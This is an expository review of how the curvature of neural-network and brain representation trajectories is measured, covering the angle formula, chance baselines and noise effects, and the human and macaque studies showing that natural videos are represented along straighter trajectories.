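# Curvature and straightening of representation trajectories across the layers of neural networks

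## What a representation trajectory is and how its curvature is measured

When a neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a video clip, it produces a list of numbers for each word or frame. Each list defines a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Connecting the points in order gives a path called the sequence's representation trajectory. Researchers measure how sharply the path bends and compare the bending at different depths of the network. They call a decrease in bending relative to some earlier stage "straightening".

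Researchers study curvature because it affects how easily a trajectory can be predicted. If a trajectory is straight and moves at a steady pace, repeating the step between its last two points gives the next one. This is called linear extrapolation. According to the straightening hypothesis, some systems straighten trajectories because straighter ones are easier to extrapolate. Psychophysicists proposed this in 2019 for human vision, with experiments on short video clips. In 2023, researchers applied the idea to language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The measure of curvature uses only school geometry, but its definition helps determine which conclusions a drop in curvature can support.

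### Layers, tokens and points

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs new numbers. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations, which together form an activation vector. The space of all possible activation vectors at a layer is its activation space.

Each frame of a video is a grid of pixel values, so it is a point in a high-dimensional space even before a network processes it. To get a trajectory at some layer of an image network, one runs the frames through the network one at a time and records that layer's activation vector for each. Each vector depends only on its own frame.

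A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Each layer also copies in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for the tenth token of a sentence comes to reflect the nine before it. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that recurs throughout this research, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore gives ten points in a 1,600-dimensional space at each layer. The points at each layer form one trajectory, so the sentence has 48 trajectories, which can have quite different shapes.

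### The formula

Write x_1, x_2, …, x_n for the points of one sequence at one layer. The steps between neighbouring points are the difference vectors

v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k

and the curvature at each turn is the angle between one step and the next:

c_k = arccos [ (v_k · v_(k+1)) / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_(k+1)‖) ]

The fraction in the brackets is the dot product of the two steps divided by the product of their lengths, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. A trajectory of n points has n − 1 steps and n − 2 angles, and its curvature is the average of those angles in degrees. A curvature of 0 means the trajectory is a straight line, and 180 means every step reverses the direction of the one before.

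A path through the points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1) in the plane has two steps, (1,0) and (1,1). Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√2 and the path turns by 45 degrees. The calculation is the same in 1,600 dimensions.

This angle differs from the cosine similarity between the points themselves, a common measure of how alike two representations are. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* that cosine similarity compares the frame vectors, while curvature compares the differences between successive frame vectors. For example, the path through the points (100,0), (101,0) and (101,1) makes a right angle, even though the vectors from the origin to neighbouring points are less than one degree apart.

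Some work needs a curvature value for each token rather than an average over the whole sequence. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) average only the last three angles up to a given token, which span five points, and call the result contextual curvature. They chose three angles because longer windows did not improve their predictions.

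### Baselines and signs

Papers usually report curvature as a change from a baseline, and rarely as a raw value. The baseline and the sign convention differ between papers, which makes their results hard to compare.

In vision, the baseline is the curvature of the pixel trajectory. Harrington and colleagues subtract it from the curvature at a layer, so a negative number means that the network has straightened the clip. Language has no pixels, so Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, adapted the vision formula by treating tokens as frames and using the first layer as the baseline. They also subtract the baseline from the later layer, so negative means straighter. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, keep the first-layer baseline but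 subtract the later layer's curvature from the first layer's, so positive means straighter. The same straightening therefore appears as a fall in a plot from the 2023 paper and as a rise in one from the 2026 paper.

Another convention is to report cosines instead of angles. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a network that learns from pixels to predict its own next internal state, reports the mean cosine between successive steps, so higher values mean straighter paths. This gives almost the same information, but a mean cosine cannot be converted exactly to a mean angle. For example, a path with one turn of 0 degrees and one of 90 degrees has a mean angle of 45 degrees, but its mean cosine is 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees.

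The two baselines also differ in how continuous they are. The pixel trajectory has some continuity because consecutive frames of a real clip resemble each other, but consecutive words need not, so the trajectory in a language model's first layer has little. A ten-degree drop in curvature from pixels is therefore not equivalent to a ten-degree drop from a first layer. For this reason, the language papers include further comparisons. Hosseini and Fedorenko ran the same sentences through an untrained GPT-2 XL, and Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each text. A plot of mean curvature against layer number is called a curvature profile, and most claims in this field are about the shape of one.

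### What a random path looks like

Whether a curvature of 100 degrees is high depends on the curvature expected of an unstructured path, which has two possible values in high dimensions.

If each step goes in a random direction, independent of the last, the angle between two steps is nearly always close to 90 degrees in many dimensions, although in a plane it could be anything. An appendix to *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this by symmetry. If the coordinate system is rotated so that the first unit vector lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two vectors is the first coordinate of the second. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. With 384 dimensions that is about 0.051, or 2.9 degrees either side of 90. With GPT-2 XL's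 1,600 dimensions, the typical deviation is 1.4 degrees. Real activations spread unevenly over their dimensions, so the angles scatter more widely. If nearly all the variation lay in 20 directions, the same rule would give about 13 degrees.

The angle is larger if the points themselves are independent, each placed at random around a common centre. The steps v_k and v_(k+1) share the point x_(k+1), which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. Their dot product therefore averages −N, where N is the average squared distance of a point from the centre, because the other terms average to zero. Each step is the difference of two independent points, so its squared length averages 2N. The cosine is −N/(2N) = −1/2, and the angle is 120 degrees.

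*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) restates the theorem that independent Gaussian points in d dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, about √(2d) when each coordinate has variance 1. Three points at equal distances form an equilateral triangle. Its inner angles are 60 degrees, so a path around it turns by 120 degrees at each corner.

"Chance level" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean 90 degrees, the curvature of a path of independent steps, or 120 degrees, the curvature of a set of independent points. King and colleagues describe the curvature of early layers in language models as near chance. For those layers 120 is the more natural reading, because a token's vector there depends mostly on which token it is, and neighbouring tokens are usually different words. Both figures stay the same if only every second point is kept.

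### What noise does to a straight path

Most trajectories are neither purely random nor purely straight. A useful intermediate case is a point that moves along a straight line in steps of length s, with some independent noise added at each stop. Let N be the total variance of the noise, summed over all dimensions. The steady motion contributes s² to the dot product of neighbouring steps. The noise at the shared point contributes −N, for the reason just given. The squared length of each step is s² plus the noise from its two ends, 2N. In high dimensions, then,

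cosine ≈ (s² − N) / (s² + 2N)

With no noise, the cosine is 1 and the path is straight. As the noise grows, the cosine falls toward −1/2 and the angle rises toward 120 degrees. Even a little noise raises the angle considerably. When N = s²/100, so the noise is a tenth the size of a step, the angle is 14 degrees. At N = s²/10 it is 41 degrees. At N = s² it is exactly 90 degrees, the same as for a random walk, even though the underlying motion is steady.

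Curvature can therefore fall from one layer to the next for at least two reasons, and the angle alone is not enough to distinguish them. The layer may have made the underlying path straighter, or it may have left the path unchanged and reduced the jitter around it relative to the length of a step.

A trajectory's curvature can fall from 120 to 100 degrees without the trajectory acquiring any persistent direction. If a random walk with independent steps replaces the straight line and the noise stays, the s² in the numerator disappears, because independent steps have an average dot product of zero. The cosine becomes −N/(s² + 2N), which lies between −1/2 and 0 for any s and N, so the angle lies between 90 and 120 degrees. The angle falls as the steps grow relative to the noise, and is about 100 degrees when the noise is half a step in size. This matters for language models because Hosseini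 and Fedorenko's scatter plots for GPT-2 XL show sentence curvatures from roughly 100 to 130 degrees.

### Curvature and linear extrapolation

The case for caring about curvature is that it governs how well linear extrapolation works, and the relation is simple enough to write down. Repeating the last step from x_(k+1) predicts the point x_(k+1) + v_k. The true next point is x_(k+1) + v_(k+1). The miss is the distance between the two steps, and when both have the same length it equals

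2 sin(c/2) step lengths

where c is the angle between them. The natural rival is the laziest forecast available, that the next point will be where the current one is. That forecast always misses by exactly one step length. Extrapolating does better only when 2 sin(c/2) is less than 1, which means only when the angle is below 60 degrees. Above 60, repeating the last step is worse than predicting no change.

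A more flexible forecaster could scale the last step before adding it. With the best scale, the error is the part of the new step perpendicular to the last one, which has length sin(c), again in step lengths. This error is largest at 90 degrees, where the last step carries no usable information about the next. Beyond 90 degrees it shrinks again because the best scale is negative, so the forecaster steps backwards. At 120 degrees the best move is half a step back, to the midpoint of the last two points. This is sensible for independent points, where the best guess is near the average.

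| Angle | Example | Error, repeating the last step | Error, best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | straight line, steady pace | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | moderate turn | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 60° | break-even with "no change" | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 90° | independent steps | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 120° | independent points | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 180° | full reversal | 2.00 | 0 |

The values for GPT-2 XL are a problem for the simplest version of the straightening hypothesis. When a sentence's curvature drops from 120 to 100 degrees, repeating the last step predicts the next point better, but the error is still about one and a half step lengths, which is worse than predicting no movement. With the best rescaling of that step, the error rises from 0.87 to 0.98. The hypothesis can still hold, because a mean of 100 degrees may include some turns well below 60, and a transformer can draw on the whole context rather than the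 last two points. But a fall in curvature that stays above 90 degrees does not by itself show that linear extrapolation has become useful.

A curved path can still be predictable. When points are evenly spaced around a circle, the path turns by the same angle c at each point, and the next step is exactly 2 cos(c) times the last step minus the one before it. A forecast based on the last two steps therefore has no error. Curvature measures the difficulty of one kind of forecast, which extends the path in a straight line from its last step.

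A trajectory's departure from a straight line can also be measured as a distance instead of an angle. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) fits a straight line by least squares to a model's vectors for the three preceding words, extends the line by one word, and measures the distance from that point to the model's actual vector for the current word. Unlike the angle, this error depends on the length of the step as well as its direction, although the correlation between error and step length was only 0.16 in the smallest GPT-2 model.

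The interpretation of another result in the same paper depends heavily on the choice of chance level. Barenholtz tests whether the fitted line points in the direction of the next step, using the absolute value of the cosine between them. At the middle layer of the small GPT-2 the average is 0.44, against a chance value of 0.029 for random vectors in 768 dimensions. One word further on it drops to 0.10. Barenholtz takes this as a sign of short-lived continuity. However, the fitted line and the next step share a point, as neighbouring steps do. For a line through three independent points the expected cosine is −1/2, so the absolute value would be 0.5, and one word later it would be close to zero. For a line through five points the absolute value would be 0.45, and Barenholtz measured 0.39. The middle-layer result is therefore roughly what one would see with no continuity. Taking the absolute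 value also discards the sign of the cosine, which would have shown whether the trajectory was carrying on or turning back.

### What the measure leaves out, and what distorts it

Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling a whole trajectory does not change its curvature. A shift cancels in the differences between points, a rotation preserves angles, and a scaling factor cancels in the cosine. Invariance to scale is useful because residual-stream vectors tend to grow with depth, and a measure in units of length would mostly track that growth.

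Curvature also doesn't depend on the length of the steps. If a step of length 1 is followed by a step of length 100 in the same direction, the curvature is zero, even though a prediction that repeated the first step would miss the next point by 99. King and colleagues therefore compute two other measures over the same kind of window, one for the length of the vectors and one for the length of the steps, to check that curvature is not a proxy for either.

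Because the angle has no sign, the average can be the same for a path that keeps turning one way and a path that turns alternately left and right. In the plane, a path of equal steps that makes twelve 30-degree turns in the same direction returns to its start, while one that alternates directions forms a shallow zigzag that moves steadily away. Both have a curvature of 30 degrees. King and colleagues list other properties that a single number over a few points cannot capture, including how many dimensions the trajectory occupies and whether nearby trajectories converge or spread apart. Hosseini and colleagues supplement the angle with a count of each trajectory's effective dimensions, a measure of how much of its variation lies along a single direction, and a version of Menger curvature, which uses the circle through three points.

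Rescaling the coordinates unevenly does change the result, which matters because trained transformers often have a handful of coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate climbs steadily from token to token while all the others jump about independently. The noise formula applies, with the climb as s. If the climb per token is three times the size of everything else combined, the curvature is 43 degrees, even though only one coordinate in a thousand or more changes steadily. A large coordinate can also increase the curvature. If it spikes at a single token and then returns, the steps into and out of that token are nearly opposite, so the turn there is close to 180 degrees whatever the remaining coordinates do.

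The spacing of the points is the other main source of distortion. On a smooth curve, sampling twice as often halves the angle at each point. For example, 18 points round a circle give turns of 20 degrees, and 36 points give turns of 10. Noise reverses the effect, because finer sampling shortens the steps without reducing the noise. The straight path above, which had a measured curvature of 41 degrees, has one of 71 when sampled twice as often. Curvatures of videos at different frame rates are therefore not comparable. For text, the choice of unit causes a similar problem. Hosseini and Fedorenko use tokens for most of their analyses but whole words when they relate curvature to surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is given the words just before it. Barenholtz keeps only the last token of each word. A rare word that the model splits into four tokens adds three more points to a trajectory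 when every token is used than when only the last is kept.

### Trajectories and layer-to-layer paths

The literature also uses "trajectory" for a different object. The activations for one sentence form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A trajectory, as defined here, runs along a row, so the layer stays fixed and the token changes. A layer-to-layer path runs down a column, following one token's vector from the first layer to the last. In a transformer, the difference between one layer's vector and the next is exactly what the layer added to the residual stream.

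The same formula gives the angle along a row and down a column. A small angle along a row means that the representation moves in a steady direction from one token to the next, while a small angle down a column means that successive layers move a token's vector in nearly the same direction. Either can be true without the other. A finding that "curvature falls with depth" compares whole rows with each other, so it doesn't show whether any single column is straight.

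He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measure both in one model, Qwen3-4B, and call them trajectory curvature and layer curvature. For the columns they add a length-to-chord ratio, the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, which equals 1 for a straight path and grows as the path winds. In their data, both kinds of curvature happen to dip at the last word of a sentence. Other work from 2025 and 2026 uses layer-to-layer paths to study where in a network prediction takes place, and its numbers are not comparable with a curvature profile.

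## 2019 to 2021: human perception and visual cortex straighten natural videos

The idea of measuring curvature came to this research from the study of human vision. In 2019 the neuroscientists Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli proposed that the visual system recodes images so that natural videos follow straighter trajectories than they do in pixels, and they tested this on human observers. In 2021, with several colleagues, they reported a similar but smaller effect in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

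### The hypothesis and its sources

Hénaff's doctoral thesis, *Testing a mechanism for temporal prediction in perceptual, neural, and machine representations* (2018), motivates the hypothesis with the delay in visual processing. Signals take about a tenth of a second to get from the retina to the brain areas that make decisions and plan movements. An animal that acted on its latest image would misjudge the position of a moving car by several metres, so it has to predict.

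Video is hard to predict from pixel values. Suppose a single bright dot moves one pixel per frame across a dark screen. Any two frames differ in two pixels, so all the frames are equally far apart, and the trajectory turns by 120 degrees at every frame, as it would for independent random points. Linear extrapolation would predict a dot of double brightness at the current position and negative brightness at the previous one. If each frame were represented by the dot's position instead, the trajectory would be a straight line. The straightening hypothesis is that the visual system does something similar for natural scenes in general.

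The idea builds on efficient coding, Horace Barlow's 1961 proposal that sensory neurons preserve the information in natural signals while removing redundancy. A predictable signal takes little capacity to transmit because the sender only has to transmit the small prediction errors, as in video compression. Efficient coding explains most where capacity is limited, such as in the optic nerve. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli argued that prediction could be a goal of later stages, where saving capacity matters less.

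Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2002, contributed the idea of using change over time as a training signal. It learns features that change as slowly as possible over a sequence, since an object's identity usually changes far more slowly than the pixels do. A slow representation takes short steps, whereas a straight one can take steps of any length as long as their direction stays constant. A car that crosses the view quickly and steadily could have a long, straight trajectory, which a slowness criterion would penalise.

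The third source is the "untangling" account of object recognition by James DiCarlo and David Cox (2007). Images of a cup from every angle and in every light form a surface in pixel space, which winds around the surface for a glass so closely that no flat boundary separates the two. DiCarlo and Cox proposed that the visual system flattens these surfaces until a linear rule can tell the objects apart. A video of one cup is a path along the cup's surface, so straightening many such videos might flatten the surface too, without labelled images. Straightening is stricter than untangling because each video must lie along a line, but it doesn't depend on any definition of an object.

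Hénaff also contrasts the hypothesis with predictive coding, in which higher brain areas send predictions down and lower areas pass up only the errors. Predictive coding specifies what neurons at each stage should represent, while the straightening hypothesis specifies only the shape of the representation's path. Researchers can therefore use the same measure to test for straightening in people, recorded neurons and artificial networks.

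### Inferring curvature from judgments

Nobody can read a perceptual trajectory off a person the way one reads activations off a network. What an experimenter can measure is how easily the person tells two frames apart, and that gives a distance. Distances are enough, because three points fix a triangle. If d₁₂ and d₂₃ are the lengths of two successive steps and d₁₃ is the direct distance from the first frame to the third, then

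cos c = (d₁₃² − d₁₂² − d₂₃²) / (2 d₁₂ d₂₃)

On a straight path, the direct distance from start to end equals the sum of the two step lengths. The more it falls short of that sum, the sharper the turn.

The researchers got the distances from an AXB task, in which an observer sees three images in a row, each for 200 milliseconds with half a second between them. The first and last are different frames of one clip, and the middle image repeats one of them. The observer presses a button to report whether the first or the last was the odd one out. Each clip had 11 frames and therefore 55 pairs, and each observer did 1,000 trials per clip, or about 18 per pair. The images filled a ring between 2 and 12 degrees of visual angle from the point of gaze, and the researchers used an eye tracker to check that the observer kept looking at the centre.

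The analysis treats each glimpse of a frame as a point scattered by random noise around the frame's true position. It measures the distance between frames in units of that noise, and psychophysicists write this distance as d′. A standard formula converts the distance into accuracy. Leaving aside lapses of attention, viewers answer correctly 60% of the time when frames are 1 unit apart, 79% at 2 units, and 97.5% at 4 units.

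The method needs every pair of frames to estimate curvature. Suppose neighbouring frames are 1 unit apart. Over two steps, expected accuracy is 79% for a straight path and 68% for a path with a right-angled turn. With 18 trials, the standard error is about ten percentage points, so one triple of frames can barely distinguish the two. Over four steps, expected accuracy is 97.5% for a straight path but 79% for a path that makes a right-angled turn in a new direction at every frame, because that path ends only 2 units from its start. The evidence about curvature comes from how fast accuracy rises with the separation between frames, across all 55 pairs.

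Hénaff tested simulated observers and found that computing curvature from the 11 points that best fit their answers gives a large bias toward 90 degrees. The fit captures chance errors in the data as well as the signal, and these errors shift the points, adding jitter to the path. The noise formula in the previous section implies that even a little jitter bends a straight path considerably.

The researchers therefore never committed to one trajectory. For each candidate curvature c they asked how probable the observer's answers were, averaged over all the trajectories that such a curvature allows:

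P(answers | c) = ∫ P(answers | trajectory) P(trajectory | c) d(trajectory)

They described a trajectory by the length of each step and the angle and direction of each turn, with the angles spread in a bell curve around c. They estimated c as the value that makes the answers most probable. Computing that probability exactly would require an integral over too many dimensions, so they maximised a lower bound on it. In simulations with true curvatures from 0 to 180 degrees, their estimates were close to the true value on average.

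The estimation method still isn't perfect, so every result comes with a control. After fitting an observer's data, the researchers built a simulated observer with the same step sizes, rate of careless errors and number of trials, but gave its trajectory the curvature of the pixels. They then ran the full analysis on the simulated observer's answers. Any change in curvature in these simulated observers comes from the method.

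### Natural clips, fades and fog

Eighteen people took part, one of them an author. The 12 natural clips lasted about 300 milliseconds on average, roughly the time the eye rests between jumps, and included water, prairie grass, bees, a smile and people walking. The researchers excluded observers who answered fewer than 70% of trials correctly, because their short trajectories give unreliable angles. That left 35 observer-clip pairs. The researchers first ran the experiment with six clips, then repeated it with six new ones and got the same result.

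For one observer and clip, curvature fell from 99 degrees in pixels to 8 degrees in perception. Across all pairings of observer and clip, the median change was −23 degrees, compared with +4 degrees for the simulated controls.

A visual system that straightened every sequence would produce this result without being adapted to natural scenes. The second experiment therefore used artificial sequences that fade linearly from the first frame of a clip to its last, so every frame in between is a blend of the two. These sequences have zero curvature in pixels, and for human observers their curvature rose by a median of 53 degrees. It rose by 29 degrees in the controls, because error can only raise the estimate when the true curvature is zero.

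The third experiment tested whether all sequences that are straight in pixel space become curved in perception. Nine observers saw sequences in which one image changed steadily in contrast, as a view does when fog sets in. Curvature rose by 31 degrees for these sequences and by 21 degrees for the controls.

| Sequence | Curvature in pixels | Median change, human observers | Median change, simulated controls | Difference between medians |
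|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural clips | curved (99° in the example) | −23° | +4° | −27° |
| Artificial sequences | 0° | +53° | +29° | +24° |
| Contrast changes | 0° | +31° | +21° | +10° |

The researchers emphasised the 22-degree difference between the raw medians for the two kinds of pixel-straight sequence. The controls also differ, and subtracting them reduces the difference to about 14 degrees.

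The fall in curvature for natural clips is the firmest result. The method alone does not explain it, and it is large enough to matter for prediction, though less than the single example suggests. If a clip has a curvature of 99 degrees in pixels and the median reduction of 23 degrees, its perceptual curvature is 76 degrees. With equal steps, the error from predicting that the last step will repeat drops from 1.52 step lengths to 1.23. This agrees with Hénaff's calculation, in which the error of linear extrapolation fell by a median of 33% of a step. For such a clip, predicting no change would still do better. The published analysis also tested predictors that combine three to five earlier frames and can therefore follow a path that bends at a constant rate. They too made smaller errors on the perceptual trajectories than on the pixel trajectories.

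The artificial sequences are weaker evidence that the visual system is tuned to natural scenes, because almost any nonlinear transformation bends a straight line, and a curvature of zero can only increase. The contrast changes partly answer this objection, since their curvature also starts at zero but rises less. However, they are simple as well as natural. A contrast change multiplies one fixed pattern by a varying number. A linear filter multiplies its response by the same number, and squaring the response squares that number. In both cases the responses stay on a single line from the origin, so many elementary operations would keep the sequence straight even if it never occurred in nature. A fade between two different images may not stay straight once the responses pass through a nonlinearity.

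### A model that straightens in two stages

Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli ran the same clips, one frame at a time, through a model of the early visual system to see how straightening could arise. The first stage imitates the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay between the eye and the cortex. Each unit compares a small spot with its surroundings, then adjusts for the local brightness and contrast. The second stage imitates the primary visual cortex (V1), where many cells respond to edges of a particular orientation. This stage applies filters at four orientations and six spatial scales, squares their outputs, and adds them in pairs.

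The second stage straightens the trajectory because the filters are paired. The two filters in a pair have the same orientation and scale but are a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. When a striped pattern drifts past, their outputs are A cos φ and A sin φ, where A is the strength of the pattern and φ is its position within a cycle. As φ advances, the point formed by the two outputs moves around a circle. If the pattern moves an eighth of a cycle per frame, the path turns by 45 degrees each frame. The sum of the squares is A² for every value of φ, so the circular motion disappears and only slower changes in strength remain.

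In Hénaff's figures, the first stage lowered the curvature of natural clips by 7 degrees, and the two stages together lowered it by 23. They raised the curvature of artificial sequences by 12 and then 18 degrees, and kept contrast changes nearly straight. Human observers showed larger effects on both natural and artificial sequences. AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, did not straighten the natural clips.

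The model reproduces the direction of all three effects, although nobody fitted it to video. This makes it plausible that straightening begins early in vision. It also weakens the claim that the purpose of straightening is prediction, because tolerance to small shifts and lighting changes is useful for other reasons, and straightening could be a by-product of that tolerance.

### Recording trajectories in macaque V1

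The model implied that V1 itself should straighten natural clips. *Neural straightening of natural videos in macaque primary visual cortex* (Bai, Hénaff and colleagues, 2018) gave preliminary support for this from five populations of neurons. The full study, *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (Hénaff, Bai and colleagues, 2021), reported on seven populations of up to a few dozen neurons each in four anesthetized macaques.

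The experiment used 20 natural sequences, made from ten clips shown at their original size and at double magnification. Another 20 sequences faded from the first frame of each natural sequence to its last. Each frame appeared on its own for 200 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond blank. All 440 images appeared once per round in random order, for 50 rounds. The monkeys never saw a clip play, so the researchers assembled the trajectories afterwards by putting the responses back into frame order.

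A neuron's response is a count of electrical spikes, and the counts vary from one presentation to the next. A busy neuron varies more than a quiet one, so a difference of three spikes means more at a low rate than at a high one. Hénaff and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each neuron's mean count λ before measuring any angles:

y = (2/σ) sinh⁻¹(σ√λ)

Here σ describes how much the neuron's overall responsiveness drifts. When σ is close to zero, y is 2√λ, and going from 1 spike to 4 covers the same distance as going from 4 to 9. After the rescaling, the distance between two frames reflects how well the neurons distinguish them, which matches the unit in the human experiments.

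Neurons also fluctuate together. If the whole population is more excitable on one trial, most of the counts rise at once. This shared variation, called noise correlation, can change the angles substantially. For example, two neurons might have equal noise with a correlation of 0.8, and the first step of a trajectory might raise only the first neuron's response. If the next step changes only the second neuron's response, the ordinary angle between the steps is 90 degrees. Measured in units of discriminability, the angle is 143 degrees if the second neuron's response rises and 37 degrees if it falls.

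In the recordings, including the correlations between neurons in the distance formula made a negligible difference, but they mattered in the earlier step of inferring the trajectories from the spike counts. Treating neurons as independent in that step makes their shared fluctuations look like information about individual frames. When Hénaff and colleagues ignored the correlations, their curvature estimates for many trajectories were very different, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

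The null model serves the same purpose as the simulated observers in the human study. For each population and clip, the researchers simulated neurons with the same responsiveness and noise as the recorded ones, but with a trajectory as curved as the one in pixels. They estimated the curvature of this simulated trajectory with the same method they used for the real data, then subtracted the average of these estimates from the real one to get the relative curvature. Without this step, bias in the estimation method could be mistaken for an effect of the brain. In one example with 39 neurons, curvature fell from 83 degrees in pixels to 19 in V1. The null model's estimates averaged 88 degrees, so the relative curvature was −69.

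Each dataset is the response of one population to one sequence. The 127 natural datasets that met the criteria for a good fit had a median relative curvature of −9.9 degrees, while the 119 artificial datasets had a median of +24.4 degrees. Tested individually, 23 of the natural datasets were significantly straighter than the null model, compared with about three expected by chance. The average effect is therefore well supported, but most natural datasets do not show it clearly on their own. The 127 datasets are also not independent, since they come from seven populations and ten original clips, so the test across datasets somewhat overstates the certainty.

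Clips with dense textures, such as prairie grass, straightened more than those with isolated objects, such as a smiling face. This variation was consistent, and Hénaff and colleagues used it for a more demanding test of the link with natural scenes. Natural images have similar statistics at different magnifications and frame rates, so a clip that V1 straightens strongly at one scale should straighten strongly at another. For natural clips, straightening had a correlation of 0.80 between magnifications and 0.71 between frame rates. For artificial sequences, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.14, neither significant. The two frame rates share half their frames, which could inflate the agreement, but the artificial sequences share frames in the same way and show almost no agreement. This test doesn't depend on the starting curvature being zero, so it supports the distinction between natural and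 artificial sequences better than the difference in medians does.

Halving the frame rate raised the pixel curvature of one of Hénaff's example clips only from 105 to 111 degrees, whereas it would double the angles on a smooth curve. Pixel trajectories of real scenes are jagged at both timescales. In the early recordings, V1 straightened them by 9 to 11 degrees whether Hénaff used every frame, every second frame or every third frame.

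### The part that complex cells play

Hénaff and colleagues next asked which properties of V1 neurons produce the effect. They fitted a model to each neuron using only its responses to drifting stripes and flashed bars. The model has four filters with the same orientation and scale, each shifted a quarter of a cycle from the next. It discards negative filter outputs, squares the rest, adds them with adjustable weights, and divides by a measure of the image's contrast. With most of the weight on one filter, the model behaves like a simple cell, which responds to an edge only at a particular position. With equal weights, it behaves like a complex cell, which responds to an edge anywhere within a small region.

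The model predicted the responses of single neurons to film frames poorly, with a median correlation of 0.07. It still captured the general shape of the population trajectories, since the relative curvature of its predicted trajectories correlated with the measured values at 0.79 across the 40 sequences.

The 0.79 correlation pools natural and artificial sequences, so it partly reflects the difference between the two groups. Within each group, the correlation was 0.63 for natural sequences and 0.02 for artificial ones. The artificial sequences differed less consistently from one another, which left the model less to explain.

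Hénaff and colleagues changed the model to find which component was responsible for its success. Removing the step that divides by contrast or turning every unit into a complex cell made little difference, but turning every unit into a simple cell made the model much less successful. Most of the model's success therefore comes from pooling filters at different positions within a cycle, as the example of the drifting stripes would suggest.

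However, pooling does not explain the size of the effect. The model's median relative curvature for natural sequences was −0.6 degrees, compared with −9.9 in the neurons. The model ranks the clips fairly well but hardly straightens the typical one. The 2019 model straightened much more, using a complete bank of ideal complex cells preceded by a retinal stage. The 2021 model includes only the recorded neurons, many of them simple cells, and has no retinal stage. Hénaff and colleagues suggest that the fit would improve with earlier stages of processing or with surround suppression, in which stimuli around a neuron's receptive field reduce its response.

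### Why perception is straighter than V1

The human and monkey experiments used largely the same clips, but Hénaff and colleagues put the average straightening at about 30 degrees in human perception and about 10 degrees in monkey V1. In preliminary data, Hénaff found a correlation of 0.71 across sequences between the change in V1 and the change in perception, although this figure pools natural and artificial sequences.

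One possible explanation is that the electrodes missed the most relevant neurons. Populations that fired more strongly showed more straightening, and the most responsive ones showed almost as much as human perception. A film frame activates millions of neurons, and a sample of a few dozen is unlikely to include the ones it activates most strongly. Firing rate also explained why V1 straightened clips more at their original size than at double magnification, since the original clips suited the recorded neurons better.

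Another explanation is that later visual areas straighten the videos further. The second visual area, V2, receives most of its input from V1. Hénaff's first attempt to measure curvature there failed because V2 neurons fired too weakly, probably because of the anesthesia. The neural responses to different frames were so similar that noise obscured the angles of the trajectory. For *Neural straightening of natural image sequences in macaque V1 and V2*, Bai, Hénaff and colleagues (2019) instead used awake monkeys trained to hold their gaze. They recorded four V1 populations and three V2 populations with 16 clips, and found straightening in both areas, with more in V2.

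Nguyen, Bai and colleagues gave the numbers in a 2026 conference poster, *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*, and also tested a third explanation for the gap between human perception and V1. The human observers had seen images that covered both central and peripheral vision, whereas the V1 recordings involved only the periphery, so the gap could arise if peripheral vision straightens less. The researchers measured human perception of six clips at three positions in the visual field. The median change in curvature was −45.7 degrees at the centre of gaze, −58.8 just outside it and −40.4 in the periphery. Peripheral vision straightens strongly, so position does not explain the gap.

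In two awake monkeys, Nguyen and colleagues found that curvature fell by a median of 2.7 degrees in V1 and 10.5 degrees in V2. They conclude that perceptual straightening arises from a cascade of stages. The larger reduction in V2 supports this, since both figures come from one study with the same clips. But the V2 reduction is only about a quarter of the perceptual straightening people show in the periphery, and the V1 reduction is smaller than the 9.9 degrees found in anesthetized animals. Either areas beyond V2 contribute most of the perceptual effect, or recordings from small samples of neurons underestimate the straightening in each area. Recordings from later areas with the same clips would help decide between these explanations.

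### What static, shuffled frames leave untested

The straightening hypothesis is about time, but the experimenters deliberately showed the observers and the monkeys the clips only as separate still frames in random order. Neurons blend their current input with what came just before, which lowers curvature whatever the input is. If each response is the average of two successive inputs, the curvature of even a sequence of independent random points drops from 120 degrees to 90. Showing separate frames in random order rules out blending as the explanation, so the straightening in these experiments must come from how the visual system represents each image.

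The price is that the experiments exclude much of what vision does with a moving scene. Some V1 neurons respond to motion in one direction, most neurons adapt to recent input, and signals circulate between neurons for some time after an image appears. Hénaff and colleagues expect these mechanisms to increase straightening, on the grounds that objects have inertia and move along nearly straight paths over short times. No one has tested this in vision with the methods described here, although Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, have since studied brain responses to continuous speech. The monkey experiments also used only grey images. Which scene information straightening depends on, whether brightness, colour or the difference between the two eyes' views, is the subject of a 2026 conference abstract, *Which Visual Features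 Shape the Representational Geometry for Prediction?*

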